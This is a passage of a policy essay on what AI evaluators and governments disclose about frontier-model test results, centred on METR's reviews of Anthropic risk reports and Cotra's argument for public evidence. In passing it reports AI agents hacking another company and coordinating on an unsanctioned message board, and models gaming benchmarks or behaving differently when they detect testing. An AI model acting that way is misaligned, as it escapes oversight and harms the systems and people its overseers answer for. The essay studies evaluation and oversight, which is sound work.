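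The exemption covers only information that comes from a person outside the government. In 2010 a federal appeals court refused to apply it to records of the Federal Reserve's emergency loans, because the Reserve Banks had generated the information. By the same reasoning, a score that CAISI produced with its own exercises should fall outside the exemption. A developer could reply that the score reveals confidential facts about its product, and no court appears to have settled the question for AI models.

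A cooperative research and development agreement, which federal laboratories use for joint work with companies, can close this gap. The law prohibits the laboratory from disclosing confidential information that the company provides. It also lets the laboratory withhold results of the joint work for up to five years if they would have been confidential had the company supplied them. NIST used such agreements for its AI safety consortium, but it is unclear whether CAISI's testing agreements take this form. If they do, CAISI could withhold Larch's score until long after the model was obsolete, but it would not have to, because the protection for joint results is optional.

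British law leaves more room for argument. The Freedom of Information Act 2000 applies to AISI because it belongs to a government department. Section 43 exempts trade secrets and information whose release would, or would be likely to, prejudice someone's commercial interests, but the department can withhold this information only if the public interest in secrecy outweighs the public interest in disclosure. The public interest in disclosure would be strong for a finding that Larch could help criminals break into hospitals, but probably not for the details of its training method.

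Developers have stronger protection under section 41, which covers information that the department received in confidence and couldn't disclose without risking a successful lawsuit. This exemption has no separate public interest test, although a court considering a breach of confidence would weigh the public interest. Like the American exemption, it applies to information the company handed over and fits poorly with the institute's own measurements. National security exemptions may still cover some of those measurements.

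### Secrets and bad news

A developer that controls what stays confidential can protect its secrets, but it can also hide results that make it look bad. The incentive to hide them is large. Reuters noted that the companies negotiating over evaluators' publication rights were seeking trillion-dollar valuations in possible stock market listings. In June, OpenAI's communications team had the power to approve a report, though identifying trade secrets is not the main purpose of such a team.

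A company can use "commercially sensitive" to describe a product plan that a rival would copy or a result that would worry customers, and readers of a redacted report can't tell which was removed. An evaluator that has seen the unredacted report can check. For its review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) received the unredacted version and considered whether it agreed with the publicly stated reasons for the redactions.

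Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is a troubling case. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the public version said that AI was speeding up the company's research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put the central estimate just below two and said that this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

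The public statement was consistent with the estimate, and companies shorten reports for innocent reasons. But a competitor probably could not have used the doubt left out of the public version to build a better model. The public learned about that doubt because an outside evaluator had read the private version and could discuss it.

Some real secrets, such as how much AI speeds up a company's own research, are harder to handle because they are also important evidence of risk. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about this speed-up at Anthropic, but it wrote that the company had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about how to combine it. Outside criticism would be most useful in such a case, but outsiders couldn't see the evidence.

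Trade secret law doesn't resolve such cases, because its three elements don't include weighing secrecy against the public's interest in the information. The developer is poorly placed to do that weighing, since it suffers most of the harm if publication helps a rival but only a small part of the harm if the public misjudges a risk. The developer's better knowledge of its competitors is a reason for evaluators to listen to its objections, but not much of a reason to let it make the final decision.

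The candour argument is also weaker than it first appears. To speak openly, employees may need to know that an evaluator won't publish their interviews, but they don't need the company to control the evaluator's conclusion. In October, Anthropic gave METR deeper access and agreed that it would have no veto over the findings. Stan also mentions a contract, seen by Reuters, stating that the AI companies already using it let evaluators publish confidential details without the companies' consent. So at least some developers have decided that they can be open with an evaluator without having final say over what it publishes.

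### Reputation and liability

Defenders of developer control can reply that companies have good reasons not to abuse it. A developer that hides a serious danger may lose its customers' trust when the truth comes out, and evaluators may refuse to work with it again. There is some evidence of restraint. METR published a review that found a conclusion in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report inadequately supported, and it noted no specific redactions made at Anthropic's request. Anthropic also gave its model Mythos 5 access to internal documents and Slack channels and asked it whether a draft risk report had misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted anything. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company published the model's three criticisms, including that one section was "more reassuring than the full record".

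OpenAI has also let evaluators publish embarrassing findings. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and a contractor spent six days in OpenAI's offices studying how its agents had hacked Hugging Face. They reported that the agents had coordinated on an unsanctioned message board. METR wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, apart from redactions noted in the text. OpenAI deserves some credit for this, though it would have struggled to keep the incident secret because the victim was another company.

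These examples show that developers sometimes tolerate the publication of unfavorable findings. They can't show how often developers suppress such findings, because outsiders can't count the ones that developers have used an approval right to keep secret. Concern for reputation can also encourage secrecy, since a company that expects to lose customers over a finding has more reason to hide it if it thinks nobody will find out.

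Legal liability has a similar weakness. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, bars large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and investors can sue over misleading statements by companies whose shares they have bought. But a developer can often stay silent instead. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that silence alone does not violate the part of the main securities fraud rule that covers misleading statements. Investors must point to a statement that the missing information made misleading. Larch's maker could be in serious trouble if it claimed that the model was useless to hackers while blocking a report to the contrary, but an investor would have a much harder case if the company blocked the report and never mentioned hacking.

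## The view that evaluators should publish conclusions and mark what was removed

METR holds a middle position, and Apollo Research shares part of it. Under this view, the evaluator decides on its conclusion and publishes it, but the developer may remove specified evidence. The evaluator then tells readers what kind of evidence was removed and how far the conclusion depends on it. This lets a company keep its training methods secret without letting it suppress findings it dislikes.

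In the invented example, the institute might publish its conclusion that Larch would help a novice attacker but can't reliably break into a defended network by itself. The company might remove a passage about Larch's training data and the layout of the simulated network. The institute would then say in its notice that the training data had no bearing on the conclusion but that the layout mattered a lot, because two successes in ten mean much less if the network was easy to break into. A hospital's head of security still wouldn't know how hard the network was to break into, but would know to ask about it.

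METR refers readers to "Our approach to working with AI companies" for its current principles. The transparency approach it adopted in October 2026 includes the right to say whether its findings depend significantly on what a company removed. Without such a statement, readers who see a redaction notice cannot tell whether the missing material was a server name or the decisive result.

Apollo Research's "Principles for Embedded Evaluations", published on 30 September 2026, centres on assessments in which the evaluator tests specific claims and reports publicly on them. For Larch, a claim might be that the model can't copy itself onto another company's servers, and the evaluator would report whether the evidence supports this. The format suits the compromise because an evaluator can give a verdict on a claim while keeping much of the evidence private. Apollo's norms from November 2025 also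 allow considerable secrecy. Apollo is careful about what it shares because its research could pose risks if misused, but it turns down work that would misrepresent its results. METR has done more to show how an evaluator might judge another party's redactions.

### How an evaluator can vouch for redactions

An evaluator can only vouch for a redaction if it has seen the missing text. In 2025, Anthropic wrote a pilot report on sabotage risk, the risk that a model acting on its own contributes to a later catastrophe. It gave METR the report both with and without its planned redactions and asked METR to comment on them publicly. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assessed the redactions on four criteria, and METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* used them again for Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026:

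1. Scope: what sort of material the company removed, and how much.
2. Justification: whether the evaluator agrees with the reasons the company gave in public.
3. Balance: whether the redactions strike a reasonable balance between the company's legitimate interests and society's interest in transparency.
4. Materiality: whether any of the missing text matters to the evaluator's substantive disagreements with the report.

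The criteria catch different abuses. A company that labels bad news "intellectual property" should fail on justification. Even if its labels are all accurate, it may still fail on balance if it hides a serious danger to protect a small commercial advantage. Materiality is the most useful of the four for deciding whether to believe the report, though METR defines it rather narrowly. Missing evidence can also matter a great deal to a claim the evaluator agrees with, and readers then have even more need to know about it because nobody is arguing the other side.

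In the pilot, Anthropic removed relatively little. The cuts covered technical details of how it filters training data and trains its models, how successive models differ, and the state of its internal research. Anthropic marked each cut where it occurred, and METR confirmed this, so readers had some assurance that the rest of the text was intact. METR accepted the company's stated concerns about misuse and commercial sensitivity, and thought publishing the details would have contributed little to safety or transparency.

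But some of the missing material was important to METR's own assessment. Anthropic had ruled out a dramatic jump in ability between an earlier model and Claude Opus 4 partly by estimating the increase in effective compute, a measure that counts better algorithms as if they were extra computation. It had also removed details of how Opus 4 differed from Opus 4.1. METR agreed that both should stay private but recommended that Anthropic summarise them. The final version left out the compute estimate but disclosed that METR had received and relied on it, and gave some details of how the two models differed.

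The Opus 4.6 report had five redactions. Anthropic attributed four of them to protecting intellectual property. METR broadly agreed, though it noted that one of these passages was only commercially sensitive. Anthropic gave public safety as the reason for the fifth, and METR would have added operational security. METR thought that some information from one passage could have been published with little harm to the company. None of the removed material had a large influence on METR's conclusions. The review also contained two major disagreements with Anthropic about the strength of its evidence, which matters because a sceptic might dismiss quibbles over labels as an easy way to look independent.

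A bigger weakness is that the four criteria apply only to text that the company wrote into its report and then removed. Much of the relevant evidence may never have been in the report. Anthropic privately answered more than two dozen of METR's questions about Opus 4.6, and METR did not review whether the answers should have been public. Some of the answers changed METR's assessment. METR had originally flagged a significant gap in information about whether Anthropic's training rewarded power-seeking. Anthropic then shared more results and explained that its automated scan had failed on 4% of the training environments, but that people had done a basic check of those. METR reclassified the gap as minor. It deserves credit for disclosing this, because it could have quietly dropped the criticism.

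The same problem was worse in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. When METR reviewed the section on automated research, it found no specific redactions that Anthropic wanted it to comment on. But the section relied substantially on private tests, internal monitoring and a staff survey, which the report only summarised. METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave out the details. A company can therefore avoid redactions by writing a vaguer report. A better notice would cover any private evidence that affected the conclusion, whether or not it had appeared in a draft.

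Evaluators should list what was removed in the evaluation itself, because a notice is of little use if readers can't find it. METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 included a general note on independence, but METR's Lucas Sato listed the redactions afterwards in a comment on the forum LessWrong. They included details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report. Sato wrote that the redactions had not affected METR's conclusions or tone.

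### The assessment of research acceleration at Anthropic

In these reviews, METR could honestly tell readers they weren't missing much. Its November 2026 assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research is a much harder test of the compromise, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative.

METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic provided free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. The access was deep, but Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR could not freely explore Anthropic's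 internal systems or unreleased models.

The main published measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. METR estimated that the score had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The confidence interval doesn't capture all the uncertainty, since other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers reduced the estimate to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models at around twice the earlier rate on well-specified tasks, but said it would not be surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

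METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. On the simplest reading of that figure, without AI's help Anthropic would still be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought that factors other than AI had probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training entirely by itself.

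METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Here is how the main items, as Bot Mutiny and others describe them, fit the six levels of disclosure:

| Level | What METR published | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| That a test took place | The evaluator, the company and the dates | Apparently nothing important |
| Terms and limits | Staffing, interviews, funding, Anthropic's redaction right and a conflict of interest | Apparently nothing important |
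| Method | The comparison of growth rates and the alternative ways of doing it | How METR weighed the confidential measures |
| Conclusion | About twice the earlier rate, with AI probably responsible for most of the acceleration | Separate figures for the individual stages of training |
| Scores | 1.9 times, the interval and the results of the alternative analyses | Key intermediate measures and estimates of algorithmic progress |
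| Underlying evidence | Benchmark results that include internal models | Details of bottlenecks and forecasts |

METR published a lot at the second level, including some things that embarrassed METR or Anthropic. It disclosed that one member of its team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. It also disclosed that Anthropic had halted a planned check of how the company divided its compute between safety and making its models more capable, before METR had reached a conclusion. This seriously limits the evaluator's ownership of its conclusions, since it can't reach one on a question that the company won't let it study. A notice about redactions wouldn't normally cover an abandoned check, so METR was right to mention it separately.

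The evidence METR did publish is also useful. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that people who looked only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with the release of Mythos, and otherwise continued at the same rate. The results from Anthropic's internal models make that argument much harder to maintain. Outsiders could not have produced those results, however many benchmarks they ran on the public models.

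### The August risk report

METR also reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. The public version said that AI was speeding up research "but not yet by a factor of 2", while the private version stated this with less confidence.

The factor of two matters because Anthropic uses it in its safety policy. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the company counts progress as dramatically accelerated if it observes or expects capabilities to advance at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. Automation by AI must also be a plausible cause. Readers of the public version could reasonably infer that Anthropic was below this threshold, but the private version would have left them much less sure.

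METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the private indicators, only 1.5% below 2. Its later estimate from the benchmark index had a confidence interval more than forty times as wide as that gap. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, but nobody can measure research acceleration precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2. "Not yet by a factor of 2" was therefore a surprisingly definite description of the evidence.

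In the companion review, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In early November, Anthropic wrote in its filing for a stock market listing that it might soon meet its threshold for dramatic acceleration. In an amended filing on 10 November, the company said it had met that threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

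The compromise worked well here. METR saw the private wording and published a less reassuring conclusion than Anthropic's, without revealing how Anthropic trains its models.

### When to trust a verdict without its evidence

Anyone who reads a verdict without the evidence behind it has to trust the evaluator. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, accepts that outside scientists will generally have to trust that evaluators aren't lying. But she argues that, as far as possible, these scientists shouldn't have to trust evaluators' judgement on hard scientific questions.

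Readers can accept some findings if they trust little more than the evaluator's honesty. If the institute reports that Larch solved 31 of 40 exercises, and it counted properly, readers can disagree about little except what the score means. To accept the acceleration assessment, they have to trust METR's judgement far more, because METR combined ambiguous private evidence with benchmark results that by themselves are consistent with anything from almost no acceleration to nearly a tripling.

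There are fairly good reasons to trust METR's honesty. It has publicly criticized Anthropic's evidence. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) found that the staff survey Anthropic cited was little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because the sample was small and because of how the questions were framed. METR's November findings also seem to have surprised its own team, which, according to Mowshowitz, had not expected substantial acceleration. This makes it less likely that METR simply found what it was looking for.

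METR's independence is more doubtful. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. Gyges also quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to recuse itself under the rules for financial auditors. Anthropic wrote in October that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in a company they evaluate, but this criterion doesn't cover social ties.

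This doesn't show that METR has softened a finding, and Gyges was writing before METR published its November reports, which weren't gentle. But METR acknowledged in the November assessment that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. Readers should therefore give more weight to METR's complaints about redactions than to the absence of complaints.

Trust in METR's judgement should depend on the conclusion. Outsiders can partly check the claim that progress has sped up. Cotra, who had not seen the unredacted report either, concluded from the public one that Anthropic had probably already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. She isn't an ordinary outsider, but any reader can work from the same published figures and disagree with her.

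The claim about bottlenecks is much harder to check. Lorica reports that METR found nothing obvious that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. This may be the most important conclusion in the assessment, since it concerns what happens next, but Anthropic removed the analysis of the possible bottlenecks. Suppose METR had considered a shortage of compute for experiments and dismissed it too quickly. An outside expert might easily have spotted the mistake if the analysis had been published. Mowshowitz reads METR as implying that the full evidence makes a stronger case than the public evidence. That may well be right, but the public can't confirm it.

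METR acknowledged that, because of the redactions, the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. Mowshowitz would also have preferred fewer redactions but was willing to accept them to get the report at all, and suggested that the US Congress should want to see the full version. Accepting the redactions seems reasonable if the alternative was no report, but that is a weaker argument for making this balance a standard, because a single case can't show how much Anthropic would have agreed to publish if METR had pushed harder.

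Caveats also tend to disappear as findings spread. *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Scripps News, 2026) summarised the result as Anthropic developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. That is fair for a news story, but METR's estimate was about well-specified tasks, and METR was unsure how far it extended to other work. Evaluators who want readers to notice a redaction should mention it next to the conclusion, in a sentence short enough for a journalist to quote. METR put its redaction summary at the top of the November assessment, which is better than leaving it in an appendix.

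State institutes could adopt most of these practices without new powers, as long as their agreements with developers allow it. When AISI and CAISI compared Kimi K3 with unnamed American models, they could have stated in one sentence whether the developers had insisted on anonymity or the institutes had chosen it, without revealing a score or naming a company.

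## The view that evidence about risk should be public by default

Even a good redaction notice leaves readers relying on the evaluator's judgement. Ajeya Cotra thinks this is a poor thing to rely on while nobody knows how to measure loss-of-control risk, the risk that AI systems escape or overpower the people who are supposed to be in charge of them. In an essay of 25 September 2026, Cotra argues that evaluators should publish as much as possible of the empirical evidence behind their conclusions about this risk.

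### Cotra's argument

Earlier that month, the heads of several AI companies had called for outside evaluators, partly to check that companies kept their promises to slow down. Cotra worried that all this talk of verifying and auditing was premature, because an auditor needs a precise claim to check and an accepted way of checking it. Her reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Reducing the risk for good will probably take shared technical standards that bind the whole industry, including in other countries.
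2. Nobody can write those standards yet, because people lack a shared understanding of how large the risk is now, what companies are doing about it and how well that works.
3. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but their training may simply have taught the models to do well on the benchmarks.
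4. An evaluator's verdict therefore depends heavily on judgement, and other scientists can't tell whether the judgement is sound unless they see the evidence.

Cotra concludes that outside investigators should spend less effort on confirming what companies say and more on producing new evidence, which they should then publish.

The argument depends mostly on its third premise. When an inspector passes a boiler after a pressure test, the owner doesn't need the gauge readings, because engineers agree on what the test shows. No comparable test exists for whether Larch, the invented model, would hide its intentions from its developer. If one existed, a bare pass or fail would be much more useful, and most of Cotra's case for publishing the evidence would disappear. The argument is also stronger for a finding about whether Larch can be trusted than for a count of the hacking exercises it solved,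 because the count takes much less judgement.

The premise is well supported, including by people with an interest in denying it. AISI has said that the science is too nascent for independent evaluations to certify a system as safe. In *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (2025), Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, including researchers at Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Anthropic, judged current evaluation practice insufficient. That paper is old for this field, but Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) still warned in November that good safety evaluations are hard to build and that researchers keep finding AI evaluations easy to game. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported that the problem is worse when models realise they are being tested, because evaluators then have to guess how those models would behave when they think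 nobody is watching.

Better access doesn't solve this problem, because evaluators still have to work out what their observations show. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to ensure that the results are useful now that companies have promised to give evaluators access.

Apollo Research wants evaluators to test developers' specific safety claims, and disagrees with Cotra about what to do first. Cotra objects that the existing claims are too vague to test and that no company's claims cover all the important questions. Apollo could reply that companies will only write precise claims once somebody insists on testing them. Both could be right, and an evaluator could publish its evidence under either approach.

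Cotra expects rival developers to be among those who benefit most from openness. Sharing safety details privately with a competitor is socially and legally difficult, so researchers learn from other companies' papers, system cards and risk reports, which rarely contain enough detail to copy a method. Cotra wants publication to help competitors learn how to monitor and align their models. Developers argue against publication because they fear it will help rivals build stronger models, and a description of a training method might do both.

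Scientists outside the industry would benefit too. They would suffer from a catastrophe like everyone else but gain much less than company employees from faster AI development, so Cotra thinks their involvement would lead to standards that balance safety and speed differently. Published evidence would also let them tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one.

Cotra doesn't expect perfect openness, because evaluators are short of staff and have to negotiate over intellectual property. METR's report on how OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face had an appendix on its methods but left out the prompts and the code. She still thinks a careful reader can interpret that report about as well as she can, which is a useful standard for judging other reports.

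### The people who bear the risk

A separate, democratic argument for openness is that people have a claim to the evidence about a danger because they are exposed to it, whether or not they can contribute to the science. If Larch helped criminals shut down a hospital, for example, the patients might never have used the model or had any say in its launch.

This argument would hold even if the science matured. Suppose a perfect auditor found that Larch had a one in a thousand chance of contributing to a disaster. Someone would still have to judge whether Larch's benefits justify that risk, and neither the auditor nor the developer has any special authority to decide that for everyone else.

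The United States adopted a similar default for hazardous chemicals. A gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. Two years later, Congress passed the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act, which makes companies report hazardous chemicals they store or release. A company can withhold a chemical's exact identity as a trade secret, but it still has to describe the chemical in generic terms and justify its claim to the Environmental Protection Agency. The agency rules on the claim if somebody challenges it.

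The democratic argument gets weaker as the evidence gets more technical. Someone who learns that the plant next door stores chlorine can ask about evacuation plans, but very few people could use a hundred thousand lines of Larch's logs. The argument strongly supports publishing the conclusion, its uncertainty and the main reasons for it. The case for publishing raw evidence depends on scientists and journalists reading it for everyone else. The argument also can't justify publishing something that would increase the danger, such as a working attack.

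### Evaluators who need checking

Huo (2026) reported doubts about the science and independence of AI evaluation in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, for NPR. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) traces the money and staff behind the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve evaluation organisations. He describes a pattern in which billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities set up evaluators, and people move between all three. METR tells its staff to consider whether a reasonable outsider who read the full details of their conflicts of interest would trust an assessment materially less. Bak-Coleman applies this test to the whole network and asks how people would feel if the companies were BP and Shell.

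Having rich donors in common doesn't show that anyone changed a finding. METR's policy is to mitigate conflicts where it can and disclose the rest. Some evaluators also turn down company money. AVERI, an AI auditing institute, took no compensation for its audit of Google DeepMind and refuses cash from frontier AI companies and their executives, according to *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

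But rules about money miss other kinds of influence. Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026) criticises AEF-1, the forum's standard for independent evaluations, for overlooking recent employment, past consulting and pending job offers. It also argues that the standard can't stop an evaluator from judging a company leniently in the hope of being invited back. State institutes face a similar pressure even though they don't depend on developers' money, because they need developers' consent to test the next model.

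Publishing the evidence lets both hostile and friendly readers check whether it supports the conclusion, whatever the evaluator hoped to find. In *Science and speculation* (2026), Cotra similarly argues that science relies on norms such as reproducibility and peer review because personal virtue is hard to verify.

This only partly solves the problem, because an evaluator that wants to please a developer can avoid asking awkward questions, and evidence it never collected won't appear in any appendix. Readers therefore also need to know which questions the evaluator wanted to study but couldn't. METR disclosed this when Anthropic halted METR's check on how the company divided its compute.

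### The rule and the data on research speed

These arguments imply that evaluators should publish their evidence about risk by default. A developer that wants an item withheld should have to show that publishing it would cause a specific harm, and somebody other than the developer should decide whether it has done so. European courts have demanded similar explanations from drug companies.

Cotra's essay doesn't call for an outside decision-maker. The closest published proposal is probably AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. It asks companies to allow the release of findings and evidence, subject only to a time-limited redaction process. Redactions could protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, privacy,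 security and public safety. The letter doesn't specify who settles a dispute, and a developer that gets to interpret "critical interests" could still remove most of a report.

The rule covers only the evidence behind findings about risk. It is much narrower than the "total research transparency" that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed as part of an arms control deal between the United States and China. Cotra's *Total research transparency would be nice* (2026) describes that plan, which would let everyone see roughly anything that any AI researcher can see, including training code.

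The law already gives outside bodies some power over what state evaluators disclose. Britain's Information Commissioner can overrule a department that refuses a freedom of information request, and American judges can order an agency to release records. Both act only after the government has refused a request, and the process can easily take longer than the model stays in use. A standing panel of experts with no stake in any developer would be quicker, if such people can be found.

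The data on how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic would be a good first case for such a panel. Anthropic's general reason for its redactions, that the information could speed up other developers, would fail under the rule because it doesn't show how any particular item would help a rival, though it may well be true of many of them.

In an item-by-item review, Anthropic should easily win the right to withhold a description of an unpublished training technique. It would have more trouble justifying withholding a figure for how much faster one stage of training had become. A rival would learn from the figure that the stage can be sped up, and perhaps where to assign its best people, but not how to speed it up. The panel might reasonably allow a range instead of an exact number.

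The analysis of bottlenecks is the hardest item. METR's finding that nothing obvious will stop the acceleration is the one outsiders most need to check, but a competitor could learn what to fix from a list of whatever is slowing Anthropic down. The panel could order Anthropic to release the reasoning without the technical specifics, though some of the reasoning might not make sense without them.

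The panel could also look at what other companies disclose. In late November, Mowshowitz noted that OpenAI had released data on its models' perplexity over time. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a falling curve is one sign of progress. Anthropic might have a good reason why publishing its own data would do more damage, such as a bigger lead over its rivals, but it would have to give that reason to someone with the power to reject it.

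METR wrote that some of the redactions were hard even to describe clearly without revealing sensitive information, so the panel would have to hear disputes about them in private. The public would still have to trust the panel, but that is better than trusting the company, which has the most to lose.

### Whether publication would work as intended

Evidence about risk is only worth publishing if someone will read it, and there is fairly good reason to think some people would. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, an online critique from the time of Claude Opus 4, examined Anthropic's conclusion that its smaller model Sonnet 4 was below the company's thresholds of concern for bioweapons. Its complaint was that Anthropic published many scores and thresholds but mostly didn't explain what the thresholds meant or which tests the conclusion depended on. This criticism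 was possible because Anthropic had published the scores, though the missing explanations limited how far it could go. More recently, Mowshowitz published a long analysis of METR's acceleration report within four days, and wrote that the report had led many people to expect powerful AI sooner.

Few people read this evidence, though, and publishing it doesn't guarantee that anyone will use it. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed et al., 2024) cites a count of 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, of which only 12 had been used to evaluate state-of-the-art models by March 2024. Defenders of openness can reply that one competent critic is enough to catch a mistake, and that evaluators will be more careful if they expect critics.

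The slowness of scientific debate is a more serious concern. Cotra's own example is Svante Arrhenius, who estimated global warming from carbon dioxide in 1896, about eighty years before anything like a consensus emerged. Frontier models go out of date in months, so evaluators need to give their own conclusions straight away and let the argument about the evidence follow.

Critics of openness can also argue that raw evidence misleads people. In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) recommends asking what an evaluation measured and what claims that supports, as a scientist would of any experiment, but many readers won't do this. A headline could misreport Larch's result of 31 out of 40 as the ability to hack three quarters of the internet. METR's evidence on research speed was ambiguous even to experts who had seen all of it.

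On this view, evaluators should publish their interpretation and methods along with the evidence, as Cotra recommends, so that readers are less likely to misunderstand it. Readers can also misunderstand a report that withholds the evidence. Anthropic's August risk report showed no raw data and could easily have left readers overconfident. The risk of misunderstanding is a good reason not to release scores without explanation, but a weak reason to hide evidence from people who could correct a misreading.

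The objection about record-keeping is harder to answer. If companies know that evaluators will publish what they find, employees may stop writing down their doubts, and managers may decide not to run tests that could go badly. According to *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks*, METR has acknowledged that disclosure could encourage developers to avoid discovering risks. METR suggests tiered disclosure, in which some information goes only to government bodies, outside researchers or trusted intermediaries. Secure computing environments could help with this, and *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* quotes Carly Tryens, who calls such an environment a middle ground between "share everything" and "share nothing".

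Defenders of openness can add that evaluators would produce much of the evidence themselves, so it wouldn't depend on what companies chose to write down. Companies also need some records themselves. A developer that stopped measuring how much AI speeds up its research would struggle to plan its spending on staff and computers. But a company can be profitable without a log of near misses or a candid staff survey, and those are the records most likely to disappear. Evaluators could protect them by keeping individual answers private and publishing only the totals. If companies still stopped keeping them, a government would have to make them compulsory.

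## The view that governments should see everything and the public a summary

On this view, the government should see everything an evaluator finds and anything the developer would rather hide, while the public gets a short account of the conclusion. A government can require a company to keep records without requiring it to publish them. Bank supervisors already keep most of what they learn from examinations secret.

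The main argument is that a government can act on the evidence in ways that a reader of a public report can't. If the institute announces that Larch, the invented model, broke into a simulated office network in two attempts out of ten, a hospital's head of security can tighten the hospital's defences. A government with the right laws could also question the developer under oath and delay the launch, and it wouldn't need a public report to do either. Developers might also show officials better evidence, since they mostly say they fear exposing their secrets to rivals, and officials don't compete with them.

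Governments can act quickly. On 12 June 2026, according to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security gave Anthropic ninety minutes to comply with an export-control directive, and public access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 stopped worldwide. A published report would be very unlikely to have that effect in an afternoon.

Governments mostly lack the power to compel answers from developers. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the lack of statutory powers over access to models among ten gaps in Britain's rules. Voluntary cooperation does not guarantee AISI access before release or disclosure of incidents. Anthropic was reportedly the first developer to keep a major model from the institute before launch when it decided not to submit Mythos 5.1,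 according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. In the United States, President Trump's June executive order disclaims any mandatory licensing. Both governments would need a new law before they could insist on seeing everything.

### The case for classified testing

CAISI oversees a task force called Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS). According to *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, the task force draws on the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the National Institutes of Health. Its tests focus on cyber security, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

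Some of these agencies know things they can't legally tell a nonprofit. Suppose testers want to know whether Larch would help somebody design a nuclear weapon. The correct answers are classified, so only people with clearance can grade Larch's answers. Anyone who saw a list of the questions Larch got right would also learn which of its answers to trust. An evaluator without clearance could report that Larch sounds like an expert, but models often do when they are wrong. Similarly, the NSA may know of unpatched flaws in common software and could check whether Larch finds them.

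This is a strong argument for keeping the questions, the answers and sometimes the scores secret, but it doesn't extend to the terms of the test or most conclusions. The June order keeps roughly the right parts secret. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) points out that, within the review process, the order classifies only the benchmarking that decides whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model". Tech Policy Press suggests keeping the benchmarks classified but publishing a rough threshold of computing power or capability, so that developers know whether the government will review their models.

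### Parliament's request for the full METR report

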